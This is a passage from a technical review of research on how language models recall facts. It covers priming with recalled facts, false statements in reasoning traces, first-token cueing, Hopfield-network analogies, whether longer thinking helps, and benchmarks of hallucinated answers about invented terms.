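Gekhman and colleagues illustrate factual priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla", a ruler from an earlier dynasty. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and gave the right answer, Birendra. They then turned thinking off and put the list in the prompt without the tenth king. The model again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

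They compare this to spreading activation in human memory, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. But here the list helps in a more specific way, by letting the model count. A model may have stored the order of succession without having stored that Birendra was the tenth king. Once it has listed the kings up to Mahendra, the ninth, it only has to recall that his son Birendra came next. The student in Sun and colleagues' example does the same by writing out π to find its tenth decimal.

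Counting can give the wrong answer even with perfect recall. Mahendra's son Gyanendra, then three years old, was king for two months in 1950 and 1951 while most of the royal family was in exile. Counting that reign makes Mahendra the tenth king. The conventional numbering leaves it out, and the model's list of nine predecessors evidently did too.

Two changes to the example would show which explanation is right. The first is to give the model only the fact that Mahendra was the ninth king. If the model needs to count, this should work as well as the whole list, but if the number of related facts matters, one fact should help less than nine. The second is to ask a question that requires no counting, such as which king held his coronation in Kathmandu in February 1975.

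Whatever the outcome, counting can't explain the general result. A model can't find a book's author or a musician's record label by counting through a sequence, and on those questions the list of facts worked as well as full thinking. The Nepal question is a vivid example of how recalled facts help, but the questions about authors, spouses and companies are better evidence for priming.

### A separate model to write the facts

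Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of recalled facts, by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the question and up to ten retrieved facts, then writes additional facts as triples such as (Mahendra, father of, Birendra). The second, whose weights never change, reads the question and all the facts and answers. During training, the researchers rewarded the first model whenever the second answered correctly. Only the added triples change, so any improvement must come from them.

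With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the average score on three multi-step question sets rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. Gains on one-step questions were much smaller, from 28.7% to 30.8% on Natural Questions, 51.6% to 54.0% on TriviaQA and 18.0% to 18.8% on PopQA. This makes sense if the added facts mostly supply a missing link between two others, because one-step questions have no such link. Sun and colleagues' recitation method, which needs no training, scored higher than the added triples on all three one-step sets, at 34.8%, 57.4% and 19.8%.

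According to a language model judge, more than 80% of the added triples contained facts that did not follow from the retrieved ones, and the model could not produce more than half of them when asked directly. However, the first model could write the answer itself into a triple and still earn the full reward. Some of the gain may therefore come from triples that state the answer rather than from priming. Gekhman and colleagues' deletion stage guards against this.

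### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls facts for itself can recall false ones. To measure the effect of false facts, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check separately each fact they had extracted from its traces. They dropped traces with no facts and traces the checker could not settle. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and hallucinated if at least one was not.

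The table shows how often the final answer was right, in percent.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a trace with no false facts | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| After a trace with at least one false fact | 26.4 | 32.2 |

These percentages pool traces from all the questions, and the model both states more false facts and gives more wrong answers on obscure ones. The gap would therefore exist even if the false facts did not mislead the model.

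Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces within each question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces, and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted each question's accuracy after clean traces on one axis and after hallucinated traces on the other, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

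A gap remains, but it is much smaller. If the lines pass close to zero, a false fact goes with a relative drop in accuracy of about 16% on the first set and 14% on the second, compared with 36% and 55% in the pooled figures. Question difficulty would then account for about three quarters of the pooled gap on EntityQuestions. Counting every question equally also lowers accuracy after clean traces on SimpleQA-Verified, from the pooled 41.4% to 31.3%, because easy questions supply more than their share of clean traces.

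Part of the remaining gap may be a statistical artefact. The accuracy after clean traces is itself an estimate from a limited number of traces, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect, the expected slope would be

V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true accuracies across questions and N is the variance of the random error. Suppose that the true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten clean traces per question, the expected slope is 0.83, about what Gekhman and colleagues found. With 30 it is 0.94. Most questions probably had more than ten, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a slope a little under 1 is not proof of an effect. The average difference between the two accuracies would be a safer measure, because errors of this kind cancel out in it.

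### Cause or symptom

Even a real gap between attempts at the same question would not show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because the attempts may differ in other ways. On one attempt, a model may settle on the wrong author early, then write false statements that fit this author and give the wrong name at the end. The early mistake would then have caused both the false statements and the wrong answer. Deleting statements that link the wrong author to the question doesn't remove all the other false statements that follow from that mistake.

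Traces that recall more facts are also more likely to include a false one. If each fact has a 10% chance of being false, 73% of traces with three facts contain no errors, but only 35% of traces with ten do. A model may well write more when it is struggling with a question, so hallucinated traces could simply come from attempts that were already going badly.

The checker may also have labelled some true facts as false. It was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, and web searches find less evidence about obscure subjects. Gekhman and colleagues checked ten facts labelled correct and ten labelled incorrect by hand, and all the labels were right. With only ten of each, the error rate for either label could still be as high as 26%.

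The direct test of cause and effect would be to replace one fact in an error-free reasoning trace with a false one and have the model answer again.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports a similar test on models that reason about molecules. Corrupting a trace's claims about which chemical groups a molecule contains hardly changed the probability of the right answer, and it changed the answer in only 1% to 11% of cases. Corrupting the same information in the question changed 16% to 78% of answers. But a chemistry model can still use the molecule in the question when its trace contains a false claim. In a closed-book question, the recalled facts appear only in the trace, so false ones could do more damage.

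False statements in a trace are often about things the model knows. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a test in which a second model finds the false statement in a trace that led to a wrong answer, then asks the first model about that fact in a separate question. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, made very few errors because it lacked the knowledge, but many where it got the fact right when asked separately. This suggests that false statements often arise from how a particular attempt unfolds, which is also why the same question can produce both clean and hallucinated traces.

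Thinking can also raise the overall hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones on its prompts.

### Keeping only the traces with true facts

Gekhman and colleagues then asked whether selecting traces by their facts would improve accuracy. They reused the 100 answers they already had for each question rather than building a working system. For each question, they calculated the share of correct answers among all 100, among those whose traces contained facts, and among those whose traces contained facts that were all correct. The table gives these shares as percentages, averaged over the questions that had answers in all three groups.

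| Answers kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those whose traces contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those whose traces contain only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The full selection gains 3.4 points on the first set and 2.9 on the second. These gains don't depend on whether false facts cause wrong answers, because false facts that only accompany wrong answers are just as useful for picking out bad attempts.

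The checker in the last row searched the web, so that result is not closed-book, and someone with a search engine would be better off looking up the answer itself. The method in the middle row needs only a model that can tell whether a trace contains facts, and it accounts for 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified and about half of the gain on EntityQuestions. Asking the model about each recalled fact in a separate question might recover some of the rest without a search, because models often know the facts they get wrong in a trace, but Gekhman and colleagues did not try this. They suggest rewarding traces with correct facts during training, so that the model would need the search engine only then.

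## Giving the model the first piece of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller hint than a list of related facts. They took factual questions that 16 open models had got wrong, began each model's reply with the first token of the right answer, and let the model finish. All but the three weakest models then got between 40% and 49% of these questions right.

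The gain from giving a model the first token of the answer fits a common description of language models as associative memories, which return a whole stored item when given part of it or something linked to it. But the first token also rules out most wrong answers, so part of the gain must come from better guessing. A control experiment suggests that models do recognise some correct first tokens, though probably in a minority of cases.

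### A network that repairs damaged patterns

The standard example of an associative memory is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, set out its two rules. The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. To store two patterns a and b, the designer gives each pair of units i and j the weight

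J_ij = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ) / N

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue x and updates one unit at a time:

xᵢ ← sign( Σ_{j≠i} J_ij xⱼ )

The table shows two patterns for a network of eight units, and a cue that is pattern A with errors in units 1 and 2.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
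| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cue | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Units 1 and 3 have the same value as each other in both patterns, so their weight is (1 + 1)/8 = ¼. Units 1 and 6 have opposite values in both, as do units 1 and 8, so those weights are −¼. The remaining weights of unit 1 are zero, because in each case one pattern cancels the other. Its update is therefore

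¼ · (+1) − ¼ · (−1) − ¼ · (−1) = ¾

which is positive, so unit 1 changes to +1. Unit 2 changes to +1 in the same way, through units 4, 5 and 7. The other six units keep their values, and the network has restored pattern A.

Recall can also go wrong. If the errors are in units 1 and 3 instead, the cue differs in two places from A and in two places from the mirror image of B, which is B with every sign reversed. Nobody stored that mirror image, but it is also stable, and the network settles into either it or A depending on which unit it updates first.

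### From Hopfield networks to attention

A classic Hopfield network can store only about 138 random patterns per 1,000 units, even if it may make small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, describe a modern version whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units and which usually needs only one update. It computes the similarity s of the cue to each stored pattern, multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results. The new state is then a weighted average of all the patterns, in which pattern m has the weight

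p_m = exp(β · s_m) / Σₙ exp(β · sₙ)

and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. In the example, the cue's similarity is 4 to pattern A and 0 to pattern B. With β = 1, A gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%, so a single update nearly restores it.

Ramsauer and colleagues point out that attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens, follows the same formula. The current token's vector is the cue, the vectors of the tokens it can attend to are the stored patterns, and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) notes that the match is exact for a single attention head without learned transformations of the vectors. But real models have many heads and transform the vectors. Their heads also seldom pick out a single pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first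 layers mostly average over all the tokens and heads in later layers average over groups of similar tokens.

A more basic limit of the equivalence is that the patterns attention retrieves are tokens in the current text, such as the words of the question. The result therefore describes how a model looks things up in its prompt, and does not show that a model stores facts from training in the same way.

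### Worked examples as cues

An early attempt to apply the idea to prompts came from Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, which treats the solved examples in a few-shot prompt as cues. Zhao proves, for one layer of attention, that the retrieval error is at most the sum of two terms. One is the distance between the target and the example pattern that the model relies on. The other grows with

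(M / t) · e^(−γδ)

Here M is the number of vectors in the context, and t is the number that carry the useful pattern. δ is the margin by which those vectors resemble the query more than the closest competing vector does, and γ is a constant. An extra example can therefore do harm if it increases M but not t. Zhao tested this by giving the model only the most helpful example for each question, chosen using the right answer. Performance was best with that one example and dropped when the prompt included more.

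Zhao also proposed a practical method that scores each candidate example by how well the model does on 100 training questions when the prompt contains only that example, then uses the highest scorers for every question. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Examples in the prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.5 | 41.6 |
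| Five chosen at random | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Five chosen by Zhao's method | 62.5 | 59.9 |

Zhao compares the improvement from adding examples to a finding about human memory, that people can have a word stored but be unable to recall it without a cue. However, most of the gain came from examples chosen at random, which may have taught GPT-3.5 the format and the kind of reasoning the task needs rather than making a stored fact easier to recall. Zhao concedes that the theory covers only one layer, ignores the order of the examples and may be only loosely connected to the proposed method.

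### Words on the tip of the tongue

*A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (Collins and Loftus, 1975) develops an earlier theory that describes human memory as a network of linked concepts. In this theory, thinking of a concept activates it, and the activation spreads along its links. A search succeeds when activation from two or more concepts meets. Anderson (1983) adds that a concept with many links sends less activation along each one.

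On this account, a hint helps because it adds a source of activation. Suppose that "Oasis" divides its activation equally among 50 links and "Manchester" among 200. The Boardwalk, the Manchester club where the band played its first gig, is linked to both and receives 1/50 + 1/200 = 0.025. One of the band's albums, linked only to "Oasis", receives 0.020. Without the hint "Manchester", the club and the album would each receive 0.020, so neither would be more likely to come to mind first.

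In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot produce a word they know, though they can often give its meaning and first letter. According to the research that Sok and colleagues review, one explanation is a weak connection between the word's meaning and its sound, and the most effective cue is its first sound. They use this as an analogy for language models, without claiming that the mechanism is the same. A first token is a bigger hint than a first sound, because it averages three to four characters in their English questions and is sometimes a whole word.

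### Supplying one token

Sok and colleagues tested models from three families, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The test was closed-book but not zero-shot, because the prompt contained five solved examples. It asked for the answer alone. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with the first token of the reference answer already in its reply. The researchers left out questions with single-token answers, because the first token would have been the whole answer. Another language model marked the replies.

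The table gives results for six of the 16 models, in percent.

| Model | Questions wrong without the cue | Share of those the cue corrected | Share of right answers the cue spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 93.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 33.3 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 48.4 | 48.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.8 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
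| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 32.3 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

Counting both gains and losses, the cue raised the accuracy of the largest Llama from 75.0% to 83.5%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of errors in all but the three weakest models. Sok and colleagues connect this to Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models fail mostly at recall.

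Sok and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty at each token by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, entropy at the first token was lower for the right one 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

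### How much the token gives away

It is easy to work out what the cue does to a model's probabilities. If the answer a begins with the token t, then its probability after the cue is

p(a | q, t) = p(a | q) / p(t | q)

and every answer that does not begin with t drops out. The cue leaves the remaining answers in the same order as before. The experiment therefore asks whether the right answer was already the model's favourite among the answers that begin with that token.

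A model can pass this test even if it initially gives the correct answer a low probability. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and gives Athens a probability of 60%, London 25%, Paris 10% and Prague 1%, with the rest on cities that begin with other letters. It will answer Athens. If the reply has to begin with "P", the probability of Paris rises to 0.10/0.11, or 91%, and the model will answer correctly.

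Several results suggest that this narrowing accounts for a good part of the gain. The cue helped more when the first token was longer. For the largest Qwen, it raised accuracy by 8.1 points when it was a single character and by 16.6 points when it had at least four. On a set of questions translated into seven languages, the same model gained 18.3 points in English but only 3.7 in Russian, where the first token is a single character for 88% of the answers.

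Sok and colleagues also had two Llama models answer each question 16 times with a chain of thought. The table shows how often the cue corrected errors on questions that at least one of these attempts got right, and how often it corrected the other errors.

| Model | At least one of 16 attempts was right | No attempt was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 59.9% | 26.6% |
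| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.0% | 33.8% |

They treat a right answer among the 16 as a sign that the model has encoded the fact. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, who instead tested encoding by giving the model the original text with thinking off. Some questions are also easier by any method, which would produce a difference between the two columns too. If the models really lack the facts covered by the right-hand column, narrowing the candidates was enough to correct about a quarter to a third of the errors there. If some of those facts were stored, narrowing accounts for a smaller share.

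### Right and wrong beginnings

Sok and colleagues designed a control, the crossed cue, to separate recognition from narrowing. They used only questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates, meaning the most probable tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. They paired questions from the same set whose answers were of the same type, such as a person, a place or a date. The model then continued each question once from the first token of that question's right answer and once from the first token of its partner's, which could not begin a right answer. For a question about an Olympic host city, the two cues might be the beginnings of "Paris" and "London".

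The pairing also matched tokens that the model gave similar probabilities before seeing either cue. In the main results, these probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.7. Every token is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another, so a token like "Leon", which tends to lead to "ardo" whatever the question, cannot bias the comparison between right and wrong cues.

Sok and colleagues argue that if the cue only narrowed the candidates, the model should continue both beginnings with equal confidence. They measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation. The table gives the results in percent.

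| Model | Changed its answer after the right token | Changed its answer after the wrong token | More confident after the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74 | 78 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60 | 63 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83 | 89 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 80 | 83 | 60.0 |

All four models abandoned their first answer about as readily for a wrong beginning as for a right one. They were more confident after the right one in 60% to 67% of questions, and with 1,485 to 2,845 questions per model, chance cannot explain the difference from 50%. The effect is modest, though. If a model recognises the right beginning in a share r of questions and is otherwise equally likely to favour either, it will favour the right one in

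r + (1 − r)/2

of them. The measured figures correspond to an r between 20% and 33%.

The control rules out the possibility that the models respond only to the type of answer, the identity of the token or how probable the token was beforehand. However, the 40% to 49% of errors that the cue corrected still reflect both recall and a shorter list of candidates. The control compares confidence, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

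Some of the preference could also come from a general impression of the subject. If a question about a composer is paired with one about a tennis player, both answers are people. A model that knows many composers but not this one might still continue the composer's name more confidently. Sok and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with narrower types of answer, such as separating cities from countries. The share of pairs in which confidence was higher with the right tokens fell only from 72.2% to 68.8%, so a broad difference in type is not the main cause. But even the narrower types could pair composers with tennis players.

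A model that answers correctly when given the first character may not be able to find that character itself. Without using the reference answers, Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit, and keep the answer with the highest probability. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, although the right answer was among the 36 for 64.2% of questions. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued the right character more confidently than its own in only 39.9% of cases. First-token cueing is therefore a way to study errors, and using it in practice would require a source for the token, such as a search engine.

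### A metaphor for writing prompts

People can mean three different things when they call a language model an associative memory, and different evidence bears on each. The loosest is advice to put things linked to the answer in the prompt. Zhao's choice of examples follows this advice, and so does Inoshita's namesake method, which uses "associative memory" to mean a model's store of famous people.

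Better scores support giving the model the first piece of the answer, but they are weak evidence about how its memory works, because relevant text in a prompt can help however the model stores its facts. The metaphor of cueing a memory is also loose enough to fit nearly any result, since any failure can be blamed on a poor cue.

### A prediction about behaviour

On a stricter reading of the term, part of a stored item should bring back the rest, and a cue should help only if it matches the item. Sok and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and lowered it for every model on every English question set. A plausible but wrong token lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by 7 to 15 points, whereas the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:",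 made almost no difference.

These results alone are weak evidence, because any system does worse when it has to begin its answer wrongly. The preference for right beginnings in the crossed-cue control is better evidence, because a system without the relevant knowledge would not show it.

The reversal curse counts against a strict comparison between language models and Hopfield networks. In a Hopfield network, the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i, so either half of a pattern can restore the other. But Berglund and colleagues' models learned links in only one direction.

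### A claim about the mechanism

The strongest version of the claim is that the network retrieves facts the way an associative memory does. The scores and the cueing experiments cannot establish this because they measure only the model's output. Interpretability researchers study the computation itself.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied models ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to a Llama 2 with 7 billion. The models' main task was to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is", with 15 countries and 15 wordings. To find out which attention heads matter, the researchers replaced each head's output in turn with its average over prompts about various countries, and measured how much the score of the correct capital fell.

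In the smallest GPT-2, two of the 144 heads mattered most. Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy information about it to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, then strengthen or weaken the output of individual heads, and a late block adds a component that moves the prediction from "France" towards "Paris". The researchers converted the internal state after each layer into word probabilities and found that the country's name became noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

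Lv and colleagues compare the late step to applying a function, get_capital(X), to the country that the heads supply. But one of the two heads can turn some countries into their capitals by itself.

This process is associative in the broad sense that one item leads to another, but it differs from repairing a damaged pattern. Attention mostly fetches the country from the prompt, which is the kind of retrieval that Ramsauer and colleagues' equivalence describes. Most of the fact seems to come from the feed-forward blocks, which work more like a table that maps a country to its capital. Such a table would also help explain the reversal curse, since an entry that maps France to Paris need not map Paris to France.

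The evidence covers small models and facts they recall easily. It does not show what happens inside a network when a fact is stored but the model starts its answer with the wrong token. Applying the same methods to questions that a model answers correctly only after a cue would show whether the late layers had already moved towards the right answer before the cue.

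## Thinking longer, and training a model to recall

Gekhman and colleagues found that turning on a model's thinking improved its recall. But in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), most of 14 reasoning models were no more accurate on closed-book questions when they thought for longer, and several gave more wrong answers. Training has worked better. In 2026 several groups rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions, and the models then did better on questions they had not been trained on, though seldom on the very hard ones in SimpleQA.

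### More effort, same accuracy

To make the models think longer, Zhao and colleagues raised the effort setting for GPT-5 and o4-mini, and the thinking budget in tokens for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For open models such as Qwen3, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

The researchers used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of FACTS, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The prompt told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so a reply could be right, wrong or a refusal. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 80% of the questions when given this instruction, so the researchers removed it for those two models.

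Thinking longer barely changed accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. Gemini 2.5 was the clearest exception. Both versions gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then nothing more at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues think the smallest budgets cut the thinking off midway. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of tokens while planning how to recall a bail amount and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it finished thinking but gave a wrong amount.

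Wrong answers often became more common. From low to high effort, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for the open model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### Whether the model answers at all

Nearly all of these changes came from models attempting or declining more questions. Of the new wrong answers GPT-OSS-20B gave at high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% were to questions it had refused at low effort. Grok-3 mini improved mostly by refusing more questions. Of the wrong answers that extra thinking removed, 93.1% became refusals and few became correct answers.

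The share of all questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts times its error rate on those attempts. A model that attempts half the questions and gets 25% of all questions right gets 25% wrong. If it attempts three quarters and still gets 25% right, it gets 50% wrong.

Zhao and colleagues read some of GPT-OSS-20B's traces to see why longer thinking made it more likely to answer. In one, the model first guesses that a scientific society honoured a researcher "maybe in 2005". It then refers to a CV and a list of fellows, neither of which it could consult, and concludes fairly confidently that the year was 2005, which is wrong. They call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they measured how far into a trace the final wrong answer first appears. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

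That measurement is weaker than it looks, because the high-effort traces were over eight times as long. If the traces that ended in wrong answers lengthened as much as the average, the wrong answer first appeared later, after about three times as many tokens, and the model kept writing for much longer afterwards. That left plenty of room to repeat the answer and invent support for it.

### What extra thinking cannot supply

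Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any amount of thinking can achieve. Let A be the right answer to a question c, M the trained model, T everything the model writes, and R its final answer. The text depends on the right answer only through the model, and the final answer depends on it only through the text, so

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the training text never contained the fact and nothing else hints at it, the right-hand side is zero, and the model can only guess however long it thinks. With m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

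Pr(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

For m = 1,000 and no information, this bound puts the error rate at 90% or more. A blind guess is actually wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is loose.

The theorem is right but doesn't explain the flat scores by itself, because it doesn't limit the recall of facts that a model has stored. Leading models had stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and extra thinking could in principle help models recall such facts. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and distinguish questions on which a model lacks information from those on which it only needs more computation. The theorem doesn't determine which group a given SimpleQA question belongs to.

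In their last experiment, GPT-5 mini answered 200 questions written for systems with web search. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### Right answers that thinking spoils

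Thinking can correct many answers and spoil many others while average accuracy stays flat or rises slightly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3's answers to each question with thinking off and on. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which thinking corrected a wrong answer, then the percentage on which it made a right answer wrong. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

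| Qwen3 size (parameters) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 / 5.4 | 8.8 / 4.7 | 16.8 / 1.8 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 5.5 | 8.0 / 1.0 |
| 8 billion | 11.7 / 7.5 | 9.4 / 8.1 | 6.0 / 0.9 |
| 14 billion | 10.5 / 6.8 | 9.0 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 1.3 |
| 32 billion | 10.2 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 7.6 | 5.0 / 1.1 |

Thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score by only 4.2 points, but it changed whether the answer was right on 19% of the questions. It made the model miss about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking. On Natural Questions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Thinking rarely did harm in maths, probably because each step follows from numbers in the problem, whereas a model unsure of a fact has nothing in the question to check it against.

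For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Britain did hold the island until 1958, so the model may have recalled something true and drawn the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that when thinking turns a right answer into a wrong one, the reasoning trace often contains phrases like "Hmm, not sure".

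Random sampling would change some of Qwen3's answers even if the model answered twice in the same mode, so thinking did not cause every spoiled answer. If a model gets a question right half the time, its answer will go from right to wrong in a quarter of pairs of answers and from wrong to right in another quarter. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of a mode with itself, so the 7.5% includes both harm from thinking and changes due to chance.

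Their training data are better evidence that the harm is real. For 76,523 TriviaQA questions, they sampled six answers with thinking and six without, and kept the questions on which one mode was clearly better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a question counted as favouring direct answers only if the six answers without thinking included at least five more correct ones than the six with thinking. If the model gets a question right half the time in either mode, chance would produce such a gap about 0.3% of the time. They kept 5,660 questions (7.4%) in total, but don't report how many favoured each mode.

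### The direct answer as a reference

Wang and colleagues used these questions to train the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more probable. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, here 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Its advantage is the difference from the group's average,

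Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. (Wang and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation.)

Normally every answer in the group includes thinking. If the model thinks about Christmas Island eight times and answers wrongly each time, every reward is −1 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues instead drew six answers with thinking and two without. If the six are wrong and the two are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each thinking answer has an advantage of −0.5 and each direct answer has one of +1.5. Training then discourages the thinking that led to the wrong country. The same comparison encourages thinking on questions where it helps.

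This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score over six question sets from 22.8% with ordinary thinking to 25.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 27.6% to 29.6%. Training on the same questions with thinking answers alone reached 23.3% and 27.9%. The choice of questions mattered as much as the direct answers did. With 5,660 randomly chosen questions, the smaller model averaged 22.9%, almost no gain. Selecting the useful questions took about 918,000 sampled answers for each model.

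A simpler idea is to predict in advance whether a question needs thinking. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, but using it scored lower (21.5% and 26.6%) than thinking every time. The questions that models answer worse after thinking are apparently too similar to the rest for the classifier to pick out.

The most striking result is doubtful. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 4.6% to 9.0%, which is 44 more right answers out of 1,000. On the full SimpleQA, which those questions come from, it rose only from 5.0% to 5.8%, or about 34 more out of 4,326. The verified set accepts a range for numerical answers, which may explain part of the difference, but the result needs to be replicated because the gain nearly disappears on the larger set.

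### Questions about things that do not exist

Some questions have no answer to recall. *PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented terms and names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". It excludes any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A reply counts as a hallucination if it treats the invented thing as real. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Google's Gemma 3 said North Tarrytown, New York.

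The table gives the percentage of replies that treated an invented term as real, for some of the 23 models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
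| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |

The two reasoning models were good at spotting an invented term when asked whether it existed, but far worse when the question took its existence for granted. They fabricated more than most ordinary models, but Gemma 3, which has no built-in thinking, fabricated the most. The models also differ in their training, so the table can't isolate the effect of thinking.

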